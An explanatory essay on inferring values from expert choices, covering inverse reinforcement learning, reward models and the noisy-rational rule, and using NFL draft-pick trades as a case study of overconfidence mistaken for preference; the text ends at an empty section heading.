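# Learning values from expert choices when the experts are reliably overconfident

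## How choices are turned into values, and where overconfidence enters

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people value from the choices they make, known as revealed choices. Engineers use it when they cannot write a goal down directly. The inference is less reliable when people choose badly. A large enough record of choices will mostly average out an expert's mistakes if they go in every direction, but if they all go the same way, a larger record only makes them look more like a preference.

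In the annual draft of the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football, teams take turns choosing young players and may trade their turns. Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, describe a trade in which one team gives up the 12th and 31st picks for the 4th. A program learning to run a draft from such trades might infer that the team values one outstanding player more than two good ones. But perhaps the team wants to win games, like every other team, and is too sure that the player it intends to choose will turn out to be outstanding. The trade would be the same in either case. Massey and Thaler hold that teams do give up too much for early picks, though other researchers dispute this. The dispute can matter to a program only if the program has some way to infer a value from a trade.

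### The rules of the draft

Under NFL rules, each of the 32 teams gets one pick in each of the draft's seven rounds. Teams pick in reverse order of the previous season's finish, from the team with the worst record to the champion, and they can trade picks before and during the draft. In 2017 the Kansas City Chiefs gave the Buffalo Bills three picks to move up and take Patrick Mahomes, who was later named Super Bowl most valuable player more than once. People remember trades like that one, so it is worth checking how such trades turn out on average.

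A salary cap limits what each team may spend on its players in a year. It rose from $34.6 million in 1994 to $128 million in 2009. Draft position largely determines how much a player's first contract pays. In the years that Massey and Thaler studied, the league gave each team a separate allowance for new players, larger for teams with high picks, and a drafted player could sign only with the team that chose him, typically for four or five years. So a team that trades for an early pick gives up other picks and also uses salary that it cannot spend on anyone else.

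The salary cap also makes the choices easier to interpret. Massey and Thaler point out that a rich owner in baseball or European soccer can indulge a taste for stars, and nobody could call the price too high without knowing that owner's utility function. Under a cap, paying a star more leaves the team less to pay its other players.

### What a choice depends on

A choice under uncertainty depends on what the chooser wants, what the chooser believes will follow from each option, and how well the chooser acts on both. Any of these could explain the trade. The team may simply want a star, perhaps to sell tickets. It may overestimate the player's chance of success, or it may believe (a possibility Massey and Thaler raise) that rival teams rate him just as highly and will take him first. Or the general manager, who has eight minutes to make a first-round pick, may miscalculate.

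Some motives are hard to classify as wants or errors. Massey and Thaler list anticipated regret among the biases that push teams toward early picks. A team may take a famous prospect because missing out on a superstar would be especially painful. If the owner still cares about avoiding that pain after reflection, the trade gave the owner something of value, and the program should record the motive as a want.

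Most methods for inferring preferences from choices assume what the chooser believes. The usual assumption, rational expectations, is that the chooser's probabilities are the true ones. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe this as a strong assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the methods developed by economists and computer scientists. They also describe a study of professional tennis that inferred beliefs instead. Because a server's reward is clear, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the researchers could treat it as known and infer what the servers believed about where to aim. They attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. If they had assumed accurate beliefs and inferred the reward, they might have concluded from the same serves that the players preferred one side of the court.

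### Reward functions, imitation and inference

A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. In chess, a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and that is enough for a computer to learn by trial and error to beat any human player. Nobody knows quite what reward function to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust repeat.

Imitation avoids the problem by training a system to make the choices the expert would make, errors included, without assuming those choices are good. A program trained this way on the league's past trades would trade up about as often as the teams do and on about the same terms.

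Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour and an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, in a reward function with 360 million parameters. The routes computed from that function were 16 to 24 percent better than the earlier ones on the developers' measure of quality.

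IRL is more attractive than imitation when conditions change. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that copying an expert's behaviour into a new setting can fail, whereas a program that has the expert's reward function can work out what to do there. If the league changed what it pays early picks, an imitator would keep trading at the old rates, while a program with the right reward function would adjust. But a wrong reward function is worse than a wrong habit, because the program also applies it to new settings. A program that has misinterpreted the teams' overconfidence as a preference for early picks will pursue those picks even in settings where no team ever made the error.

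A reward model scores outputs, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs. For example, a rater reads two chatbot replies to the same question and marks the better one. After training on many such choices, the model can score replies that no rater has read. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score higher, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

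### The noisy-rational rule

Both IRL and reward models need a statement of how choices come from rewards. The standard one is the noisy-rational rule, or Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it in a general form: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's expected reward). Written out for an option c, with R(c) for its expected reward,

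P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × R(c′)) over every available option c′.

The division only makes the probabilities add up to one. The same rule applies to both comparisons and demonstrations, since the available options can be the two replies a rater is comparing or all the routes a driver could have taken.

The number β (beta) measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that raising β from zero to infinity moves the chooser from completely random choice to always picking the best option. Suppose that, for some team, keeping two picks is really worth 10 units and trading them for an earlier one is worth 9. At β = 0 the team trades half the time, at β = 1 about 27 percent of the time, and at β = 3 about 5 percent.

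The rule has two reasonable justifications. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the rule is the one that assumes the least beyond it, and a wider margin means a lower β. Economists derive the same formula differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the chooser always takes the best option, but some of what makes it best is hidden from the observer and varies at random from case to case. In both derivations, departures from the visible reward are random.

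The noisy-rational rule describes only random error, which is a weakness when experts are reliably overconfident. *Limited or Biased* (2022), which models human investors, separates random errors in decisions from systematic deviations from the best course. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of reward models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They argue that a fixed β treats every departure as uniform noise, so a bias that the raters share passes into the scores, and the trained system may reproduce or even amplify it.

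Suppose the team in the example is offered the same trade a hundred times and accepts it 88 times. Under the rule, unless β is negative, a chooser takes the worse of two options at most half the time. A program that relies on the rule can therefore fit the record only by concluding that the trade is the better option. With β set at 1, it infers that trading is worth about 2 units more than keeping, when trading is actually worth 1 unit less. With β set at 0.5, the inferred advantage is about 4 units. Changing β changes the size of the inferred gap but cannot reverse its sign, and data from another thousand trades would only make the program more confident in the wrong sign.

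Overconfidence alone can produce those 88 acceptances. A team that follows the rule at β = 1, wants only what the example says it wants, and forecasts the trade at 12 when it is really worth 9 will accept it 88 percent of the time. The error comes from how the expectation is computed. The team uses its own odds, but under rational expectations the program uses the true ones. The formula represents the team's wants in the reward and its slips in β, but it has no term for mistaken beliefs, so the program treats them as wants.

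*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives an everyday example. A commuter can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest and so has the highest reward, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. With the reward held fixed, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's choice of route A as an independent random error. Real people are consistent, whether from bias or habit. If the program can revise the reward, as in IRL, it will start to infer that the commuter prefers the longer walk. That may be true, but the rule doesn't help distinguish a commuter who prefers route A from one who doesn't know that route B is shorter.

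### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers several errors, which would not all distort a draft in the same way. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that psychologists use the word in three senses. Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance, as when a student believes he got five quiz answers right but got only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student expects the best score in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that these ranges contain the correct number less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*,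 report that the ranges contain it as little as 50 percent of the time, and add that people know their knowledge is incomplete but do not know how to allow for it properly.

These errors don't always occur together, and two of them change direction with the difficulty of the task. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but rank themselves too low against others, and the reverse happens on easy tasks. Overprecision is more persistent, and Moore and Healy found that the opposite error, being too unsure, is less common.

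Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for the draft. A general manager could have an accurate idea of where the team's scouts rank in the league and still put too much faith in their report on a particular player. The kinds overlap somewhat, because a team that overestimates its scouts' ability will also be too sure of their reports. In either case, the harm comes from a forecast that the evidence does not support.

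Suppose prospects average 50 on some scale of eventual performance, their true quality has a standard deviation of 10, and scouts' grades miss the truth by a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. Half the variance in grades is then real and half is error, so the right forecast moves only halfway from the average to the grade. A player graded 80 should get a forecast of 65, and one graded 60 a forecast of 55. If the team believes the standard deviation of its scouts' error is only 5, it will move four-fifths of the way and forecast 74 and 58. It will then trade as if the two players differed by 16 points, when the expected difference is 10.

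The scouts grade some players too high and others too low, but a team that allows for this properly will forecast correctly on average. The team makes a separate error by stretching every forecast away from the middle. In the example, this adds 3 points to the forecast for the player graded 60 and 9 points for the player graded 80, and it would lower the forecast for anyone graded below 50. Nobody at the top of the draft is graded below 50, so the stretch always raises forecasts there, most of all for the most coveted players. The calibration slope measures how far outcomes move, on average, when the forecast moves by one unit. Here it is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, and a slope below one means the forecasts are too extreme.

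Massey and Thaler give reasons to expect overconfidence from football teams in particular. In their first five years, first-round picks start no games in 15.3 percent of seasons and make the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game, in only 12.8 percent. Those odds should lead teams to lower their forecasts sharply for any prospect. But lowering a forecast means admitting that one cannot reliably tell the great from the good, and scouts and general managers hold their jobs because people think they can. Gathering more information may increase the overconfidence. Studies of clinical psychologists and horse-race bettors found that experts became more overconfident as they received more information, and teams collect information about prospects until the day of the draft. This evidence comes from other professions, so the argument still needs support from the draft's own record.

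A program might cope with overconfidence by fitting β to the person, which allows it to assume a less rational chooser. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulated choosers who moved about a grid of coloured squares. They fitted β on tasks with known rewards, then used the fitted value to infer unknown rewards. This worked better than leaving β at 1 for short-sighted choosers, but brought no improvement for optimistic choosers, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The inferred rewards led to worse results as the optimism grew. The simulation shows that fitting β can fail to correct for mistaken beliefs, although this kind of optimism is related to overprecision rather than identical to it, and a grid of squares is very different from a football team's draft.

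A program can infer values much more accurately when it knows the form of the error. In the simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the inferred reward was far less accurate when the program treated every chooser as noisily rational than when it modelled their irrationality correctly. Some kinds of irrationality, correctly modelled, even made the reward easier to infer.

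## Testing expert choices against outcomes: the NFL draft

Trades alone cannot show whether teams are overconfident or really prefer early picks, so Massey and Thaler also looked at how drafted players went on to perform. They inferred from the trades how much teams valued each pick, then compared that with what the players delivered. Other researchers can use the same method wherever both kinds of data exist, but few employers have them. A company seldom learns how the chief executive it rejected would have done, in the way a football team can watch the players it passed over perform for its rivals.

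The main estimates are the same in the January 2011 and September 2012 manuscripts. Massey and Thaler's 2013 article also concludes that teams significantly overvalue top picks.

### Step 1: infer prices from trades

Massey and Thaler used trades of picks for other picks to estimate each pick's market value as a share of the first pick's. They collected 1,078 trades from 1983 to 2008 and excluded those that included picks from future drafts or players, along with a few that had errors. This left 314 trades of current picks. They dropped one more because it alone changed the estimates dramatically. Dropping it made the market-value curve flatter, which worked against their hypothesis.

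They assumed that the two sides of every trade were worth the same, and that value falls smoothly from one pick to the next along a curve known as a Weibull function:

v(t) = exp(−λ(t − 1)^β)

The pick number is t, and v(t) is the pick's value as a share of the first pick's. The exponent is zero for the first pick, so v(1) = 1. A larger λ makes value fall faster, and a β below one makes it fall most steeply among the earliest picks. The two sides of the 313 trades balanced best with λ = 0.146 and β = 0.698.

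For the fifth pick, 4 to the power 0.698 is about 2.63. Multiplying by 0.146 gives 0.38, and exp(−0.38) is about 0.68, so the fifth pick trades for roughly two-thirds of the first. The same calculation gives 0.51 for the tenth pick and 0.20 for the 32nd, the last of the first round. These values form the trade price curve. A team that trades the 12th and 31st picks for the 4th gives up picks priced at 0.46 + 0.21 = 0.67 for one priced at 0.73, a slight bargain by the league's own standards.

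The curve fits the trades almost perfectly, partly because teams bargain from a shared price list. Trades that follow the list are not independent judgements of what players are worth, so a program that counted each one as separate evidence would greatly overstate how much it had learned.

### Step 2: put a value on performance

To measure performance in a way that works for every position, Massey and Thaler sorted each player's season into one of five categories: Pro Bowl selection, regular starter (at least 14 of the 16 games), occasional starter, backup with no starts, and out of the league. They then looked at what teams pay for each kind of season.

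A new player's salary mostly reflects his draft position, not his worth. By the sixth to eighth years of their careers, players have had a chance to offer their services to every team. Massey and Thaler therefore used 3,014 seasons of veteran pay to fit a formula that predicts a player's pay from his playing position and his performance over the previous five years. In this formula, a season two years back has 65 percent of the influence of the latest one, and a season five years back has 18 percent.

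Averaged over positions, the formula's values in 2008 dollars are $917,000 for a year without starts, $1.9 million for a year as an occasional starter, $4.8 million for a year as a regular starter and $8.2 million for a Pro Bowl year. Open Source Football (2023), a football statistics website, uses a simpler measure, which is the yearly pay in a player's second contract as a share of the salary cap, or zero if the player never gets a second contract.

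Both methods rely on veterans' pay, which teams set, so the measure may contain the error it is meant to detect. Anyone copying the procedure should check for this problem. The 2011 manuscript has some evidence of it. Among veterans with similar records, those drafted early still earned more at least five years after the draft. The five categories may miss something that makes these players better, or teams may be slow to change their minds about them. Massey and Thaler counted the extra pay as real value, which favours early picks and so makes their hypothesis harder to confirm.

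### Step 3: subtract salary and compare

A drafted player's surplus value is what he is worth beyond his pay. Under a salary cap, his team gains this amount because it can spend the difference on veterans. Massey and Thaler calculated surplus value for 17,155 player-seasons between 1994 and 2008, covering drafted players in their first five years. They included players who had dropped out of the league so that failed picks would count.

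| Per player and season, 2008 dollars | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Mean performance value | $4.10 million | $2.53 million |
| Mean salary | $3.08 million | $1.36 million |
| Mean surplus value | $1.02 million | $1.17 million |
| Median surplus value | $0.46 million | $0.76 million |

First-round players were clearly better. Their performance was worth 62 percent more than that of second-round players, but they cost 126 percent more.

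The null hypothesis is that teams forecast without bias and price picks by the surplus they expect. If so, the ratio of two picks' prices should equal, on average, the ratio of the surpluses they produce. Other researchers dispute that teams should aim for average surplus, and Massey and Thaler reply with tests on superstars and two-for-one trades. But if average surplus is the aim, the estimates are far from what the null hypothesis predicts. The 32nd pick trades for a fifth of the price of the first, so the first should produce five times as much surplus. Massey and Thaler estimate that the first pick produces less surplus than any other pick in the round, even though players taken first are the best on average. In their regression, surplus rises by about $25,000 with each later pick through the first round. Their smoothed curve peaks at about $1 million near the start of the second round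 and then declines.

If a pick at the end of the first round yields about $1 million a season, the first pick would have to yield about $5 million to be worth what teams trade for it. That is more than the formula's average value for a regular starter, even before subtracting salary.

Massey and Thaler warn that the general shape of the surplus curve is reliable but its precise values are not. To test how much errors in the values would matter, they raised every performance value by 20 percent, and surplus still increased through the first round. When they raised every value by 50 percent, surplus fell by about 20 percent over the round, much less than the 75 to 80 percent fall in prices. The curve had much the same shape when they repeated the analysis for wide receivers, whose main job is to catch passes, using yards gained instead of the five categories.

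### How well teams tell players apart

Valuing early picks so highly would make sense if teams could reliably tell a great prospect from a good one. Massey and Thaler found that a drafted player goes on to start more games than the next player chosen at his position 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The 52 percent figure is compatible with good judgement about two similar players. In the earlier example, prospects' true quality and scouts' errors both had a standard deviation of 10. If two players' grades differ by one point, a perfectly calibrated team expects the higher-graded player to be better by half a point, and he has a 52 percent chance of actually being better. The figure becomes a problem when a team gives up a lot to get the higher-graded player. The median gap between players at the same position was seven picks, and on the trade price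 curve, a team moving up seven places from 12th to 5th gives up about the equivalent of the 29th pick in addition to the 12th. This comparison is rough, because the 52 percent covers all seven rounds, and teams give up very little to move up seven places late in the draft.

If teams that trade up know something about a player that their rivals do not, the players they trade up for should do better than others chosen at the same point. Massey and Thaler compared 221 of these players with 3,409 others from the 1991 to 2004 drafts, adjusting for draft position. They found no difference distinguishable from zero in games played, games started, or the chances of being in the league or making the Pro Bowl. The estimates slightly favoured the players teams traded up for, who were, for example, an estimated 2.7 percent more likely to be in the league.

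Hadley, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked the same question round by round in *Redefining the draft pick valuation in the National Football League*, using 4,996 picks from 1993 to 2012. Players whom teams traded up for in the first round did significantly worse than their draft position predicted, while those in the fourth round did slightly better. They also cite an earlier study by Hersch and Pelkowski, which found that traded-up players did better than others in their first three seasons. Because these results are mixed, private information is a weak justification for how much teams give up for the top picks.

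Teams do have some skill as a group. In Massey and Thaler's data, the median draft position was 25th for Pro Bowl seasons and 169th for seasons out of the league. Whether some teams have more skill than others is less clear. In *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft*, Paine found no correlation across the 2014 to 2023 drafts between how far a team's picks beat the average for their positions in one year and in the next. The Kansas City Chiefs went from mediocre in the previous decade to best in this one, while the Seattle Seahawks went from best to ordinary. In *Flipping Coins in the War Room*, Massey likewise hypothesises that success in picking players is largely chance.

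Paine concludes that the draft is an efficient market, meaning that no team consistently gets more out of its picks than other teams would get from the same ones. This doesn't contradict Massey and Thaler, because it could be true even if every team gave up too much to move up.

### From overpricing to overconfidence

Overpricing alone does not prove overconfidence. *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League* (Massey and Thaler, 2005), the first version of the study, named four errors that should all raise the price of early picks. Two of them, overconfidence and forecasts that stay too close to the scouting report, are the stretching error in the earlier example. The third is the winner's curse: when many bidders compete for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. The fourth is false consensus, a team's assumption that its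 rivals rate a player as highly as it does.

Since all four push in the same direction, the price test cannot separate them. A team could judge its scouts' accuracy correctly and still overpay because it forgot that it was the most eager of 32 bidders. The distinction may not matter for a program that only has to correct the price, but it matters a great deal if the program will use its model of the error somewhere else, such as a hiring decision with no rival bidders.

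In a footnote that bears directly on overprecision, Massey and Thaler report that scouts predict exceptional careers more often than players go on to have them. Among the prospects whom scouts rate as future superstars, higher ratings do not go with better performance. This analysis compares forecasts with outcomes, so it needs no assumptions about salaries or trades. A researcher with the full data could estimate the scouts' calibration slope, but Massey and Thaler describe the analysis as unreported and give no figures.

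### Impatience and later wins

Teams also trade current picks for future ones. Adding these trades brought the sample to 407 trades and allowed Massey and Thaler to estimate the discount rate teams apply to future picks. The rate was 136 percent a year, which means a team will give up picks worth 2.36 next year to get a pick worth 1 now.

Most of these trades follow a rule of thumb, "gain a round by waiting a year". A team that gives up a third-round pick this year expects a second-round pick next year, and 26 of 35 one-for-one trades fit the pattern. The rule is arbitrary because the length of a round depends on the number of teams in the league. If the league expanded, the implied discount rate would change even though nobody had become more or less patient.

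This is a different error from overconfidence about players, if it is an error at all. As Nathanson (2023) points out in *Exploring the Evolution of the NFL Draft Pick Trade Market Over Time*, a general manager who must win soon or be fired has good reason to want a player now. The owner might prefer to wait. Massey and Thaler say the trades don't reveal whose preferences the rate reflects, so a program that learned the rate could not safely attribute it to the team as a whole.

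If teams overvalue early picks, those that trade sensibly should win more. Massey and Thaler added up the surplus each team gained or lost in trades over four years and compared it with the team's winning percentage, controlling for its record in the previous four seasons. In the 1997 to 2008 seasons, teams that gained more surplus tended to win more. The link was only just statistically significant, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold when they also controlled for the number of picks a team had.

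The size of the effect is uncertain too. The coefficient for the whole period implies that a team one standard deviation better at trading wins about 0.3 more games in a 16-game season. Massey and Thaler put the gain at 1.5 games for the last four years. They advise caution because teams that trade well probably do other things well. New England and Philadelphia, which did well on their measure of trading, also made better decisions than most teams about when to go for it on fourth down. The result is consistent with overpricing but is only weak evidence for it.

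### How a wrong price can last

In many markets, an investor who thinks an asset is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later at a lower price. Enough short sales push the price down. Teams can't sell draft picks short. A team that thinks the first pick is overpriced can refuse to buy it, but only the team that holds the pick can profit from selling it, and that is usually the team that finished last. Massey and Thaler compare the draft to auctions of oil leases, where a careful company can only stay out of the bidding while its rivals overpay.

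The price list helps to preserve the error. Nathanson writes that Jimmy Johnson, the Dallas Cowboys' coach, wanted a way to value the many picks he planned to collect and asked the team's vice president, Mike McCoy, for one. McCoy, an engineer, drew up the list in 1991 from a sample of the trades made between 1987 and 1990. He gave the first pick 3,000 points and each later pick fewer. The Cowboys drafted 42 players in three years and won three Super Bowls in the early 1990s, although the list can hardly explain all of that success.

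McCoy meant his list only to describe what teams had been giving up for picks, not what the picks were worth. He had summarised the teams' past behaviour by hand, as an imitation program does, and they then treated his summary as a guide to value. Staff who left Dallas took the list with them, and in 2003 the broadcaster ESPN published a version of it. Between 1983 and 2008, the typical gap between actual trades and the list halved, and the number of trades tripled to more than 20 a year. By then, Massey and Thaler argue, a general manager who traded a pick for less than its listed value risked criticism from fans and the press.

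Teams still use Johnson's chart, which the NFL describes as the most popular version, though they now have several alternatives. Hadley and colleagues describe a 2023 trade in which the Minnesota Vikings gave up two picks worth 35.2 points for one worth 35.5.

Because of this history, the consistency of the trades is much weaker evidence of what teams want. If the trades of the late 1980s were based on overconfident intuitions, a general manager with perfectly calibrated forecasts could repeat the error today by following the list.

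### What has changed since 2011

The estimates of surplus stop in 2008, and in 2011 a new labour agreement cut the salaries of the earliest picks. Quarterback Sam Bradford, the first pick in 2010, had signed for $78 million over six years, or $13 million a year, about a tenth of the 2009 salary cap. Open Source Football estimated that the first pick in 2023 would cost about $10.2 million a season, or 4.1 percent of the cap if the cap grew as expected.

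In their 2012 manuscript, Massey and Thaler wrote that the new agreement's pay cuts were small relative to the effects they had found and fell mainly on the top three to five picks, so the broad pattern remained. That is plausible for most of the first round, but harder to accept for the first pick without a new estimate, because one first-pick contract from the end of the old system took up more than twice as large a share of the salary cap as its later equivalent. Lower pay raises the surplus of the top picks, so their trade value should rise too.

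Nathanson's student paper covers 856 trades from 1983 to 2023 and shows how the trade value of draft picks changed over that period. The table compares the paper's estimates with Massey and Thaler's, giving each pick's value as a percentage of the first pick's.

| Study and period | 10th pick | End of round one or start of round two |
|---|---|---|
| Massey and Thaler, 1983–1992 | 44 | 16 |
| Massey and Thaler, 1993–2000 | 45 | 17 |
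| Massey and Thaler, 2001–2008 | 59 | 25 |
| Nathanson, 1983–1994 | 71 | 35 |
| Nathanson, 1995–2004 | 60 | 26 |
| Nathanson, 2005–2014 | 72 | 36 |
| Nathanson, 2015–2023 | 64 | 30 |

The two studies disagree sharply about the earliest period. Nathanson included trades of future picks and fitted the curve differently, so the levels are not directly comparable. Both found that prices became flatter after the 1990s, which Massey and Thaler read as slow and insufficient learning. Nathanson found that prices then steepened again, around the time top picks became cheaper to employ. Rational teams would have responded the same way, so the steeper prices are not evidence that the bias grew. The discount rate has fallen from 179 percent in Nathanson's earliest decade, but it remains high.

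More recent studies also find that performance falls more slowly than the trade value of picks, but they probably exaggerate the gap. Hadley and colleagues used a statistic that divides a team's results among its players. They estimated that the last pick of the first round is worth about 56 percent of the first pick, against 20 percent on Johnson's chart, and that the 200th pick is worth about 30 times its chart value. They left out players with missing performance records, which may have removed some of the failures. They also did not subtract the performance a team could get from an undrafted player, whom it can sign without using a pick. Subtracting that amount from every pick would lower later picks' values relative to the first. It would not reverse Massey and Thaler's result, because a surplus curve that rises through the first round still rises after the same amount is subtracted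 from every point.

A 2026 paper in *The Sport Journal* drew attention for a stronger claim, that players' performance has no correlation with the way the league values draft positions. Shaffer and Shaffer, a psychologist at Ohio State University and a high-school student, used grades for 2,544 players drafted from 2011 to 2020. The grades came from Pro Football Focus, a company that scores every player on every play. But they correlated differences, comparing the drop in the league's valuation from each pick to the next with the drop in average grade between the same two picks.

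That test would probably find almost nothing even if the league valued picks correctly. Grades of individual players near the end of the first round had a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, so an average of ten such players would typically be off by about 3.4 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 4.8. The real difference between neighbouring picks is probably much smaller. When Shaffer and Shaffer compared whole rounds, they found clear differences in grades between all of the first five rounds except the fourth and fifth. In Ohio State News' *How NFL draft position overpromises player potential*, Dennis Shaffer makes the more modest claim that draft position is related to performance, but less closely than people think.

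Their comparison of picks 21 to 32 with picks 33 to 44 is more useful. The average grades were about the same, 63.8 and 64.4, although the earlier group is worth about 1.3 times as much on Johnson's chart. (The paper wrongly states that the league values the earlier group "over 7008 times" more. That figure measures the strength of evidence, not a ratio of prices.) They also asked two high-school football players to judge 29 trades from the 2021 draft without knowing which team had traded up. The teams that traded down did better, which fits Massey and Thaler's advice, but one draft and two judges provide only weak evidence.

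Draft order could distort all these comparisons. If the worst teams, which usually pick first, are bad at developing players, early picks will look worse than they were. Late first-round picks will look better, because they mostly go to well-run teams. A bad team that traded down might then be disappointed by its new players too. Weak teams also have the opposite effect on early picks, because a new player can win a starting place more easily there, and starts raise his measured value. Massey and Thaler's test of traded-for players adjusts for draft position but not for the quality of the team.

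Comparing players picked just before and just after the end of the first round partly tests whether bad teams harm their players' performance. Unless teams have traded their picks, the champion picks 32nd and the worst team in the league picks 33rd. If bad teams did serious damage, performance should drop suddenly after the 32nd pick. Shaffer and Shaffer's grades show no such drop, and Massey and Thaler likewise note that salaries fall sharply there but performance does not.

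## Checking whether the experts want something else

A choice is a mistake only relative to some objective. Massey and Thaler assume that teams want the most valuable performance they can get from drafted players within the salary cap. In a footnote, they add that assuming teams maximise profits, winning percentage or the chance of winning the Super Bowl would be "conceptually quite similar". Much of the dispute about the draft is about whether these objectives are as similar as the footnote claims.

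Researchers who start from different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same mismatch. Massey and Thaler cite earlier work by Bronars, who assumed that the trade market was rational and pointed out that players' later pay did not match it. They reply that performance on the field can show whether the trade market or the labor market is wrong. But researchers have to choose a scale for measuring performance, and the right scale depends on what the team wants. Anyone who suspects an error should therefore check whether the choices still look wrong under other plausible objectives.

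Fame is the easiest to check. A team might want an exciting player who sells tickets and shirts even if he wins few games. Massey and Thaler doubt this, because teams share merchandise revenue equally and fans lose interest in a player who doesn't help the team win. They also repeated the surplus analysis for offensive linemen, who protect the quarterback and attract little attention from fans, and found almost the same relation between surplus and draft order.

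### Pricing picks by the chance of a star

A more serious possibility is that teams value a pick by its chance of producing an exceptional player (a right-tail objective). Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, argue that Massey and Thaler's conclusion depends on average surplus being the right goal, and that a team may reasonably care more about finding a transformative player.

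Whether this is reasonable depends on how players combine. If each player adds a fixed amount to a team's strength, two good players can replace a great one. But a team normally fields only one quarterback at a time, the player who directs the offence and throws the passes, so two average quarterbacks cannot replace a great one.

Brill and Wyner measure success by a player's second contract as a share of the salary cap, much as Open Source Football did. For each pick they model the whole range of outcomes, not just the average. They estimate the chance that the player is a bust, which rises as the draft goes on, and then the spread of outcomes among players who are not busts. The chance that a pick produces a player above some threshold r is

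P(outcome > r) = (1 − chance of a bust) × P(outcome > r, given no bust).

If a team cares only about players above r, a pick's value relative to the first pick is this probability divided by the same probability for the first pick.

Outcomes vary most at the top of the draft, even though teams know the most about those players. A contract cannot be worth less than nothing, and most late picks end up close to that floor. Early picks can also fail completely, but the successful ones may earn very large contracts. Suppose an early pick yields nothing half the time and a contract worth 10 percent of the cap otherwise, while a late pick yields nothing nine times in ten and a contract worth 2 percent otherwise. The standard deviations are 5 and 0.6 percentage points. Massey and Thaler found the same pattern in surplus value, so the two sides agree that early picks are riskier but disagree about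 whether a team should want that risk.

Under a right-tail objective, a small difference in forecasts can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a well-calibrated team forecast one player at 65 and another at 55, and the true values would vary around those forecasts with a standard deviation of about 7. If the errors are normally distributed, the first player has a 50 percent chance of exceeding 65 and the second about 8 percent, a ratio of six to one. For a threshold of 75, the chances are about 8 percent and 0.2 percent, a ratio of more than thirty to one. A team that wanted only players above 75 would therefore give up far more for the first player than for the second, even if it were not overconfident.

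Brill and Wyner found that the threshold that best reproduces the trade price curve is a second contract worth 19.7 percent of the salary cap. With that threshold, what teams give up for early picks looks sensible. Only 8 of 65 established starting quarterbacks reached it, and no player at any other position did. On the 2009 cap, 19.7 percent would be about $25 million a year, three times what Massey and Thaler's formula gives for an average Pro Bowl season.

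The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Brill and Wyner chose the threshold to match the trades. A higher threshold makes the value of picks fall more steeply, so a researcher who can set it freely has a good chance of matching a steep price curve whatever the teams' real reasons. The fit shows that a coherent objective could justify the prices, but showing that teams hold that objective would require a reason for choosing 19.7 percent that did not come from the trades.

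### One trade, three yardsticks

In the 2013 NFL draft, the Miami Dolphins traded the 12th and 42nd picks to the Oakland Raiders for the 3rd pick. Which team did better depends on how you value the picks.

Johnson's old chart of pick values gives the 3rd pick 2,200 points, the 12th 1,200 and the 42nd 480. By that chart, the Dolphins gave up 1,680 points for a pick worth 2,200.

Massey and Thaler's estimates suggest the Raiders gained surplus by trading the 3rd pick for the 12th and 42nd. Their first-round average and slope imply a surplus of roughly $0.7 million a season for the 3rd pick and $0.9 million for the 12th. The 42nd adds about $1.2 million if it matches the second-round average. The 2011 pay cuts had already made top picks cheaper by the time of the trade, so the Raiders' real advantage was probably smaller.

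Under the right-tail objective, a pick's value is the expected number of elite players it yields, and these values add across picks. Brill and Wyner's figures, given as multiples of the first pick's value, are 0.893 for the 3rd pick and 0.639 for the other two together, so the Dolphins did better again.

| Yardstick | 3rd pick | 12th and 42nd picks | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's chart | 2,200 points | 1,680 points | Dolphins |
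| Expected surplus per season, from Massey and Thaler's estimates | About $0.7 million | About $2.1 million | Raiders |
| Expected elite players, relative to the first pick | 0.893 | 0.639 | Dolphins |

The Dolphins used the pick on Dion Jordan, a defensive end who disappointed. One bad result is weak evidence about whether the trade was wise. His position is more of a problem for the star explanation, since nobody but a quarterback had reached the threshold that best fits the trades. If the Dolphins traded for a chance at a player that valuable, they gave up most of that chance by choosing a defensive end. They may have had a lower threshold in mind, but that would not justify trading so much for a pick.

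### The evidence against the star explanation

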